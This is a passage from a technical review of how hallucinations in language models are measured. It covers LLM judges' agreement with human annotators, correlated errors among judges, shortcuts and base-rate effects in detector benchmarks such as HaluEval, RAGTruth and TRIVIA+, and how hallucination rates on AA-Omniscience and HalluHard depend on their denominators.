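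The factual-correctness prompt also differed in form, since it gave the judge a series of yes/no questions. To separate the effect of the definition from that of the structure, the researchers wrote a short and a structured version of each prompt and ran all four on GPT-5-mini. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.41 (short) and 0.31 (structured) for faithfulness, and 0.71 (short) and 0.74 (structured) for factual correctness. The definition affected agreement with people much more than the structure did, and the added structure lowered agreement on faithfulness. A longer prompt with rules for unusual cases did not consistently improve on the basic factual-correctness prompt.

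The direct evidence about the cause comes from an experiment on true elaborations. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the part that answered the question, without changing the remaining words. People checked the results and rejected two, which left 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16. For example, an answer about J. D. Salinger's most famous novel had gone on to describe the plot, hero and reputation of *The Catcher in the Rye*.

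With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Deleting the elaboration removed the flag from 45 answers and added one to four others. So elaboration accounts for over half of the false positives among the full answers, but the judge flagged the other 28 even without it.

ROUGE-L did poorly on the 900 answers even with its cut-off tuned to them, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.47. The best cut-offs were mostly well under 0.1, far below the published 0.3 and 0.5. At those cut-offs, ROUGE-L made the opposite kind of error from the one in the earlier study, missing 195 of the 401 hallucinations. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words so that near-synonyms match, had a kappa between 0.32 and 0.49.

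Small judges had a different weakness, since a judge that handles the examples in a prompt may not handle ordinary answers. All seven passed a check with six simple cases, such as a right answer with a true addition and one with a false addition, but Llama 3 8B then missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers.

Longer answers were harder for every judge. The three best disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20% to 23% of another 258 answers, which had hit the length limit and stopped mid-sentence. GPT-5.4's agreement with the annotator fell from a kappa of 0.79 on complete answers to 0.56 on truncated ones, while a second annotator's fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. The study covers only English questions with short references and answers by three small models, so its kappas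 shouldn't be applied to long reports or stronger models. The researchers also didn't record how often the annotator looked anything up.

### Thirty-seven models without human labels

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of labellers, including word overlap, BERTScore-style similarity, entailment classifiers and a judge the paper calls GPT-4, which was actually GPT-4o-mini. The study generated answers with 37 models of 125 million to 70 billion parameters, but nobody labelled those answers by hand. It measured the labellers' accuracy by their agreement with existing labels on two public collections of older responses.

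On the older responses, the judge did best, with an average F1 of 0.74 (weighted by class size). An entailment classifier called Critic scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on the collection that resembled its training data. On the other collection, it scored between 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.

A useless labeller can get a good F1 score. UniEval, a trained evaluation model, classified 2,949 of 2,950 responses in one subset as hallucinated and still reached an F1 of 0.75. Most responses in that subset were hallucinated, and the researchers had chosen the cut-off that gave the highest F1, which meant flagging nearly everything. Counting the flagged responses would have shown the problem.

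The labellers often contradicted one another on the new answers. On TruthfulQA, larger models got worse similarity scores but better verdicts from the judge. Some Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low similarity scores and good marks from the judge. Without human labels, we can't tell which trend is right. The judge's criterion was also questionable. Its prompt offered five options, and Kulkarni and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was fully consistent with the reference answers but added to them. This criterion doesn't fit TruthfulQA, which is supposed to measure truth. Valjakka and colleagues found the same mismatch in other benchmarks.

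### Do judges share the mistakes of the models they grade?

An LLM judge that can't search has to rely on its training to decide whether an added detail is true, so it will approve any error it shares with the model it is grading.

Models do share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each such judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It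 also underrated models more accurate than itself.

That experiment gave the judge no reference, which is the worst case. A judge that only has to compare "Lyon" with "Paris" is less likely to be misled by errors in its own knowledge. In the data from Valjakka and colleagues, Gemma and Llama each graded their own answers among others, and with the factual-correctness prompt neither clearly favored its own. Gemma missed 33% of the hallucinations in its own answers, 28% in Llama's and 40% in Mistral's. Qwen, which wrote none of the answers, showed the same pattern, missing 31%, 26% and 34%. Llama missed more hallucinations in its own answers than in Gemma's, but it missed the most in Mistral's. Only two small models graded themselves, on a few hundred answers, and the researchers don't treat the results as evidence that self-grading is safe.

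Other biases appear even when a judge has a reference or a clear set of instructions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists earlier findings that judges favour long answers, neat formatting, answers by related models and answers that express no doubt. This last bias matters most for hallucinations because it favours confident errors.

Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If *k* judges are equally good and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as those of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong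 on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in the whole test. A researcher who keeps only unanimous labels will therefore keep these shared mistakes.

### When to trust an automatic label

Automatic labeling is safest when a question has one short answer and the judge only has to decide whether the model's answer matches a reliable reference. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a person checked 50 answers per model for each of three types of question. The judge agreed with the person on 98.0% of answers to questions with a single correct answer, 99.3% where several items were correct and 100% for ambiguous questions.

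Agreement is lower where answers need interpretation. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers and agreed with human raters on 88.3% of them. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, often one that was right but not specific enough, and accepted an answer that people rejected in only 0.9%. People accepted 28% of all the answers it rejected. An overall agreement rate doesn't separate these two kinds of error, so a validation study should report both.

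Labeling errors unrelated to a detector's scores mostly make the detector look worse. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and that the judge misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It labels 180 + 40 = 220 answers as hallucinated and 780 as acceptable. A perfect detector, one that gives every real hallucination the same high score and every sound answer the same low one, would have a measured AUROC of 0.90 rather than 1.0. If the errors affect all the detectors in a comparison equally, their ranking should stay the same.

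Systematic labelling errors are more dangerous than random ones. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong even when they are correct, which raises the scores of detectors that respond to length. Similarly, an LLM judge's factual errors favour detectors built on models that make the same errors. Adding test questions won't remove either bias, and it will make a wrong ranking look more certain. Hossain and colleagues found that, after they accounted for shared errors, the difference between two systems was no longer statistically significant in up to 28% of their comparisons.

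Hossain et al. and Valjakka et al. both recommend that researchers address this by having people label a small sample first. The sample should be drawn at random from the answers that the test will use, and the people should apply the criterion that the benchmark is meant to measure. If they label for faithfulness and the benchmark is about truth, high agreement between them and the judge doesn't show that the judge can assess truth. The sample also has to be large enough, because a judge that makes no mistakes on 50 answers could still have a true error rate of up to about 6%. It should include enough long answers to show whether the judge gets worse on them. Researchers can later use the same labels to correct a reported hallucination rate for the judge's errors.

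The sample limits what a comparison of detectors can support. If two detectors differ by 0.01 in AUROC and the judge is wrong about one answer in ten, the judge's errors may explain the difference. They are much less likely to explain a gap as large as the one between semantic entropy (0.729) and perplexity (0.584) on Mistral's answers, unless those errors correlate with the scores of one of the two detectors.

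## Why detector benchmarks mislead

Even if every label in a benchmark is correct, a detector can do well on it and badly in actual use, because hallucinations may be easier to spot or far more common in the benchmark than in actual use.

### TRIVIA+ and its seven criteria

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, list seven properties that a benchmark should have:

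- The hallucinations are natural, meaning that a model made them unprompted.
- People have checked the test labels.
- The documents are long.
- The training labels contain realistic mistakes, like the labels most developers have to work with.
- Some hallucinations contradict the document and others add to it.
- Several models wrote the answers.
- The questions cover several fields.

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks they examined has all seven features, so they built one that does, TRIVIA+. The list of features suits their own benchmark. In their table, RAGTruth lacks only the flawed training labels, which matter for training a detector but not for testing one.

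TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers, 35% of them hallucinated. The documents average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. To find enough hallucinations, the team kept only questions on which a large commercial model's answer shared almost no words with the reference answer. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) call a benchmark semi-natural if the errors are the model's own but the researchers chose conditions that make errors likely. TRIVIA+ seems closer to semi-natural than to natural.

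Eighteen annotators compared the answers with the documents, sentence by sentence. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89%. The team therefore collected up to six votes per answer. If three annotators chose between two verdicts and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 87% of the time.

Human labels like these are at least independent of the detectors under test. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of losing that independence by scoring the same detectors against labels from an LLM judge. One of the detectors was that judge with three worked examples added to its prompt. Its F1 was 0.692 on the human labels and 0.929 on the judge's. Only 74.9% of the judge's labels were correct, so the detector was getting credit for repeating the judge's mistakes. A detector built on a different model gained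 much less, rising from 0.663 to 0.708.

This is close to a worst case, because the detector and the source of the labels were nearly the same program. Training on the judge's labels did less damage. The detector built on a different model scored 0.643 when trained on them and 0.663 when trained on human labels.

### Injected errors and natural ones

The rest of this section assumes that the labels are right. Some hallucinations in benchmarks are injected, meaning that they were made on purpose. For *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT wrote 30,000 false answers, dialogue replies and summaries. For the questions, ChatGPT received a prompt with a passage, the right answer and an instruction to write a plausible but wrong answer. One example in the prompt changes "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each item and then picked the more convincing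 one.

Chen and colleagues compared detectors on HaluEval's questions and on two collections of errors that models had made unprompted:

| | HaluEval | RAGTruth (questions) | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B, F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B, AUROC | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| LLM judge, F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| LLM judge, AUROC | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

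The top row exaggerates the difference. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers and 35% of those in TRIVIA+, and F1 falls as hallucinations become rarer. If half the answers in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ had also been hallucinated, and the detector had still caught the same share of hallucinations and wrongly flagged the same share of correct answers, its F1 would have been about 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.75 on TRIVIA+. Both are still far below the 0.996 on HaluEval, even though the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the test answers.

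Injected errors are easy for a detector trained on other injected errors, because it learns what they have in common, but they are not easy for every detector. The judge's AUROC is about the same on HaluEval as on RAGTruth. In the original HaluEval tests, ChatGPT classified only 62.6% of the question-answering items correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

Answer length can reveal which answers in a benchmark are hallucinated. In HaluEval, the right answers are mostly short names, while the false ones are mostly full sentences. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) reports that word count alone distinguishes them with an AUROC of 0.970. The prompt told ChatGPT to add no more than about five words, but when the right answer is a single name, five extra words are enough to identify the false one. A financial benchmark examined in *Beyond Binary Detection*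 (2026) has a similar flaw, as its hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and its faithful ones 35.0.

Such flaws can spread when one benchmark reuses another's data. Of the 14,900 answers in HaluBench, which covers several fields, 10,000 come from HaluEval. *PARALLAX* treats HaluBench as a set of freely written answers, and the two probes that performed well in that study, SAPLMA and DRIFT, reached 0.91 on it. But Volodichev and colleagues reached 0.842 on HaluBench with a classifier given only the words of the answer, not the document. Much of the probes' apparent success may therefore come from recognising how ChatGPT writes a false answer.

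The same study found that all 22 of its methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and concluded that no method beats chance there. That conclusion seems too pessimistic, because the study used only 500 RAGTruth answers, a fifth of them for testing. Volodichev and colleagues trained similar probes on 3,921 answers from the question-answering part of RAGTruth and reached 0.88.

Volodichev and colleagues repaired HaluEval by keeping equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated answers at every length, but this left only 1,108 of the 10,000 answers. On a version of HaluBench repaired in the same way, the classifier given only the answer fell to 0.663, while their best probe, which was also given the document, reached 0.881. *CHORD* (2026) keeps HaluEval's questions and passages but has models write new answers, so the errors are the models' own.

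### A shortcut in RAGTruth

Even when a benchmark uses natural errors, a detector can take shortcuts, such as guessing from the type of task. RAGTruth combines answering questions, summarising news, and describing businesses from structured (JSON) data. The models hallucinated far more often in the business descriptions. For Llama 2 7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of these, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

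In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that ignores the answer and flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses a model's internal signals.

The rule works because AUROC compares pairs of answers, and many of the pairs come from different tasks. A detector can rank a hallucinated business description above a sound summary just by telling the two tasks apart, which a simple probe could do perfectly from the model's activations. This shortcut doesn't help within a single task, where ReDeEP scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40, worse than guessing, on business descriptions.

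RAGTruth reported its results separately for each task, and the problem arose when later work combined them. The AUROC of 0.894 that Rathmayr and colleagues obtained also comes from the combined test set, so part of it may reflect differences between tasks. However, a simple probe tested by Dubanowska and colleagues scored between 0.64 and 0.69 within each task, so the activations do carry some information about the errors themselves.

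They recommend comparing every new detector with crude rules like theirs, and having it mark the wrong part of the answer, which a detector that has only learned to recognise the task could not do. But scoring the marked words is also difficult, because people disagree about which words are hallucinated. Belikova and Rykov took 154 answers that several people had marked, and scored each person against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted shared characters and 0.29 when the marked passages had to match exactly. So a detector with an F1 of 0.30 on exact passages could be as good as a person.

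### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Researchers test most detectors on only a few datasets, as Li and colleagues point out in *OpenHalDet*. Usually the training and test answers also come from the same collection, so a shortcut that works in training still works in the test. Dubanowska and colleagues fitted detectors to RAGTruth and then tried them on answers to questions from SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia passages. These are the AUROCs with Llama 2 7B:

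| | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Probe on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |

(A sparse autoencoder is a program that breaks activations down into features that people can sometimes interpret.)

On SQuAD, the detectors did about as well as guessing. Some of the drop came from losing the task shortcut, since SQuAD has only one task. The simple probe had scored 0.69 on RAGTruth's questions, so its drop apart from the shortcut is closer to 0.18 than 0.29. An LLM judge produced the SQuAD labels, and its errors may have lowered the scores a little more.

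Detectors carry over between datasets that are similar enough. *HaluNet* (2025) presents a detector that also learns from a model's internal signals. After training on SQuAD, it scored 0.749 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 0.779 after training on Natural Questions itself. The drop was similar when it was tested on SQuAD, from 0.810 after training on SQuAD to 0.773 after training on Natural Questions. The questions in both datasets call for short factual answers, and the same model answered them.

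Averages can also hide failures. Volodichev and colleagues tested five published detectors on six sources within HaluBench. One of them, INTRYGUE, lost at most 0.01 on average when they tuned it on one source and tested it on the others. But on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, it scored about 0.4 whichever source they tuned it on, so it tended to rate sound answers as more likely to be hallucinated than the actual hallucinations. None of the five detectors scored above 0.53 on financial filings.

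*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports the same problem with language models fine-tuned as detectors, which learned particular patterns of error but were unreliable on new data. Training can still help. When Volodichev and colleagues trained probes separately for each of three benchmarks, the probes did better than the same models prompted as judges in all 12 comparisons. A company with a few thousand labelled answers from its own system can probably build a useful detector for that system. It would need to retest the detector after changing the model or the documents, and a published score from another collection can't replace that test.

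### When hallucinations are rare

Suppose that a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, and that it keeps these rates everywhere. Here is how it does on 1,000 answers from a balanced benchmark and 1,000 from a system that seldom hallucinates:

| | 50% hallucinated | 2% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught | 400 of 500 | 16 of 20 |
| Sound answers flagged | 50 of 500 | 98 of 980 |
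| Precision | 400/450 = 89% | 16/114 = 14% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

The share of answers that are hallucinated is the base rate. If the base rate is *p*, the detector's recall is *r* and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound answers, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When 2% of answers are hallucinations, there are 49 sound answers for every hallucination, so most of this detector's flags are false alarms. The detector would have to flag no more than 1.6% of sound answers for at least half of its flags to be right.

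A precision of 14% may still be acceptable if a flag only triggers another search. Out of 1,000 answers, the system would recheck 114, and only 4 of the remaining 886, or 0.5%, would be hallucinated. If the system withholds flagged answers, users lose 98 good answers to avoid 16 hallucinated ones, and many would rather risk seeing a hallucination.

Real detectors can be worse than this one. The published scores for the fine-tuned detector on TRIVIA+ imply that it caught 77% of the hallucinations but also flagged about 30% of the answers without hallucinations. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 5%.

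Base rates also complicate comparisons within a benchmark. Chen and colleagues report that every detector did worse on long documents in TRIVIA+:

| | F1, under 1,000 characters | F1, over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.508 |
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.621 |

But hallucinations were also rarer with long documents, appearing in 28% of answers compared with 40% for the shortest. That difference alone would lower the judge's F1 by about 0.09, even if the judge caught the same share of hallucinations and wrongly flagged the same share of other answers at every length. Its F1 fell by about that much, so there is little evidence that long documents made it less accurate. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell by 0.22, more than twice what the lower hallucination rate would explain. The researchers had left the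 longest 16% of examples out of its training, which put it at a disadvantage. ReDeEP has to store a table that grows with the square of the text's length, and between 14% and 22% of the test answers did not fit in the memory of a 95-gigabyte processor.

### Errors from older models

Benchmarks take time to label, so the models that generated the answers are often out of date. RAGTruth's answers come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023. TRIVIA+ appeared in 2026, but its answers come from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model from 2024.

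Most of the hallucinations in TRIVIA+ come from the weaker models. The commercial model wrote fewer than a third of the answers and hallucinated in 18% of them, compared with 41% for Gemma and 43% for Mixtral, so it produced only about 185 of the 1,123 hallucinations. A detector could miss all of these and still catch 84% of the total.

In newer models, the kinds of error change along with the base rate. In HalluWorld's grid worlds, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 34.9% of questions about what was directly visible and 30.9% of questions about cause and effect. GPT-5.5 still fails about a quarter of the cause-and-effect questions but hardly ever misreads the scene. A detector test built from GPT-4o-mini's answers would therefore contain many errors that the newer model no longer makes.

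The remaining errors may also be harder to detect, if Tan and colleagues are right that the errors a model repeats in every sample do not become rarer as models get larger. None of these studies measured the effect directly by testing the same detector on old and new models' answers to the same questions. Until someone does, a RAGTruth score is reasonable evidence of how well a detector catches the errors of 2023 models, but weak evidence of how well it catches those of current models.

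### Synthetic worlds

Worlds like those in HalluWorld could solve several of these problems. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can produce any number of test questions without paying annotators, because a program labels every answer. Researchers can also search for situations in which a new model often goes wrong. In chess, for example, Liu and colleagues start from a real puzzle position and by default play 14 random legal moves, so the resulting position is unlikely to be in the model's training data. Researchers can run such a benchmark on each new model the day it is released, so they never have to rely on old answers.

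These tests use an artificial world, but their errors are natural because, unlike in HaluEval, nobody tells the model to answer wrongly. They also allow controlled experiments in which a researcher changes one fact in the world, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the detector's verdict on the same answer changes as it should.

However, the grid-world questions are narrow. The model replies with a yes or no, a number, a position or another short answer in a fixed form, so a detector never has to divide a long answer into claims, recognise a paraphrase or decide whether a vague statement is accurate enough. The questions also concern only what the model has been shown or can work out from the rules, so they do not test whether a detector can catch an invented birthday, a false citation or an out-of-date web page.

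How the grid is presented also affects the error rate. GPT-4o-mini's error rate was 18.8% when it received the grid as a list of objects and 39.5% as a map drawn in text characters. Neither figure is obviously the right one to compare with errors about a company's documents.

Detectors can exploit shortcuts even when the labels are perfect. GPT-5.5's errors in the grid worlds are concentrated in questions about cause and effect, so a rule that flags every answer to such a question would score well above chance without examining any answers. This is the same weakness exploited by the rule that flagged every business description in RAGTruth, and the remedy is again to report the detector's AUROC separately for each type of question.

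## What a reported hallucination rate measures

The same family of models can have very different hallucination rates on different tests. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported a rate of around 1% on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics. On a harder test, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured rates between 65% and 85% for four versions of GPT-5. Both results can be right, because a hallucination rate is a fraction and the two tests count different things to calculate it.

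### Three denominators

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30. Its hallucination rate could be any of these:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10/100 = 10% | How often a user gets a wrong answer |
| Questions attempted | 10/70 = 14% | How often an answer, once given, is wrong |
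| Questions not answered correctly | 10/40 = 25% | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |

The choice of denominator can change how far apart two models seem. OpenAI reports SimpleQA error rates of 75% of all questions for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The rates are much closer as shares of attempted questions, at 76% and 54%. As shares of questions not answered correctly, they are 99% and 33%.

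A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of 0%, whether the rate is a share of all questions or only of those not answered correctly, so neither rate means much without the model's accuracy. The second rate can also rise when the model improves. If the model in the table learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it will have 80 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. The number of wrong answers is unchanged, but the second rate doubles from 25% to 50%.

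### AA-Omniscience

One of the most quoted hallucination rates uses this last denominator. It comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, where Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The current version has 3,000 questions. As Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains, models answer without tools, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as

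hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The leaderboard also gives a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures are enough to work out the others approximately:

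| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 4.6% | 22% |
| Wrong, share of attempts (ignoring partial answers) | 7% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate as defined above | 11% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right, and its 69% hallucination rate applies only to the 32% it did not answer correctly. Carbon makes fewer mistakes by all three measures, mainly because it abstains far more often.

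Press reports often leave out the denominator of a hallucination rate. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reported that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", the lowest rate of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis gives Carbon 11%. The lowest rate on its leaderboard, 4%, belongs to the earlier Gemini 4 Argon, whose net score implies that it answered no more than about 48% correctly. Voss therefore probably gave Carbon the figure for Argon. Voss may instead have confused the denominators, since Carbon's wrong answers came to 4.6% of all questions, or Artificial Analysis may have revised the result in the days after the article appeared. But "4.2% of the time" would poorly describe even Argon, which was wrong on only about 2% of all questions and left roughly half of them unanswered or partly answered.

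A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In an older version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. By the definition of the rate, this means it abstained or gave only a partial answer on 99% of the questions it did not get right.

The rate can also exaggerate a change between versions of a model. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 in September, on the original questions. The hallucination rate had risen from 63.6% to 72.6% and accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the net score had not changed. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly shows that wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Even if the number of wrong answers had stayed the same, the hallucination rate would have risen to 67%, because Fable 5.1 answered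 more questions correctly.

These September figures are not comparable with the November ones because Artificial Analysis changed the questions for version 1.1. It removed those that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had made public, added new ones and corrected others, which lowered most models' net scores. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Carbon scored 54 on the harder set, which makes the progress since the launch more impressive.

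### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because most benchmarks reward it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average. Answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A developer who trains or selects models by such scores will end up with models that rarely abstain.

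The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. With a penalty of *c*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *c*/(1 + *c*) equal to *t* and solve for *c*:

*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions to specify how cautious the model should be. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because adding one more hallucination test would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

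AA-Omniscience's net score has a penalty of 1, so it favours answering at any confidence above 50%. The penalty can decide which model comes first. On accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 beats Carbon by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 1, Carbon leads by 54 to 46, and with a penalty of 3 it leads by 45 to 2. The order changes at a penalty of about 0.54, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 35%. This calculation keeps the answers fixed, but a model told of a penalty of 3 might have abstained more often.

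No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A person brainstorming names for a quiz can tolerate guesses that a pharmacist cannot. A model can also follow a confidence threshold only if its confidence estimates are roughly accurate.

When a hallucination rate is part of a larger score, a model can also lose points by answering more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. By the rounded figures, a model in Fable 5.1's position, with 68% correct, 22% wrong and 10% abstentions, earns 6.80 points for accuracy and 1.56 for avoiding hallucination, or 8.36 in all. If it turns one percentage point of abstentions into correct answers, it earns 6.90 and 1.45, and its total falls very slightly to 8.35. Under the net score, every additional correct answer raises the total.

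### HalluHard and the cost of a citation

Abstentions matter less in HalluHard, where the model writes long answers and the test counts claims. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the model to cite a source for its factual claims.

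For the three subjects other than programming, the judge works as follows:

1. It extracts claims that come with a citation. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations per subject and checked at most five claims per answer, or 1,500 in all.
2. It searches for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It reads the full text of the pages or PDFs it finds and selects the relevant passages.
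4. It gives separate verdicts on whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either verdict is negative, the claim counts as hallucinated.

The paper's example is a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", with a correct citation to the SimpleQA paper. But that paper says the answers should not change over time. A judge that checked only whether the cited paper existed would have passed the claim.

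With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average rate of 30.2%, the best result, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode had 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. These models were among the strongest when Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, but newer ones have since replaced them. The separate rates for research questions show what search improved:

| | Source missing or wrong | Claim unsupported by the source |
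|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated invented sources for both models, but half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond what the cited source supported. Fan and colleagues suggest that the kind of source affects this rate. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, often PDFs that it could not open from the search results, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias. Opus 4.5's lower rate may therefore partly reflect its use of easier sources.

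A true claim with the wrong citation counts as hallucinated, as it would under the faithfulness criterion, and a false claim without a citation isn't counted, so none of these figures is the share of claims that are false. This standard is sensible for a lawyer or researcher who will rely on the citations. It also helps explain why GPT-5's rate is so much higher here than on LongFact. But the subjects here are also more obscure, and comparing the two tests can't show how much each difference contributes.

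The overall average also mixes units, since the programming rate is a share of responses and the three other rates are shares of claims. For programming questions, the judge looks for invented packages, imports and function calls, and fails the whole response if it finds one. The same frequency of errors therefore looks worse than it would if errors were counted per claim.

Settings that headline figures usually omit can change the rate as much as switching models does. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning turned off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Outside programming, rates tended to rise in later turns, apparently because models built on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later.

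A reported rate also depends on how researchers choose hard questions. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about made-up artworks and papers and about real but little-known ones. Models abstained more often on the made-up items and answered wrongly more often on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has learned just enough about an obscure painting to guess rather than abstain. A benchmark built from invented entities could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is when asked about real ones.

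The same answers can have a low or high hallucination rate depending on how hallucination is defined. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test that the startup Oumi ran for the New York Times, using the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Google's AI-written search summaries were correct 91% of the time after an upgrade to Gemini 3, up from 85%. But the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37% before the upgrade. The failure rate after the upgrade is 9% if answers only need to be correct, and about 60% if their links must also fully support them.

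Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The errors matter more as the failure rate falls. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, as Wei and colleagues estimated, they could account for up to a third of the 9% failure rate. Oumi also checked the answers with its own model, which can make mistakes.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the rate it produces. They need its sensitivity *s*, which is another name for recall, and its specificity *c*, the share of sound answers that it passes. If the true hallucination rate is *h*, the judge flags a share

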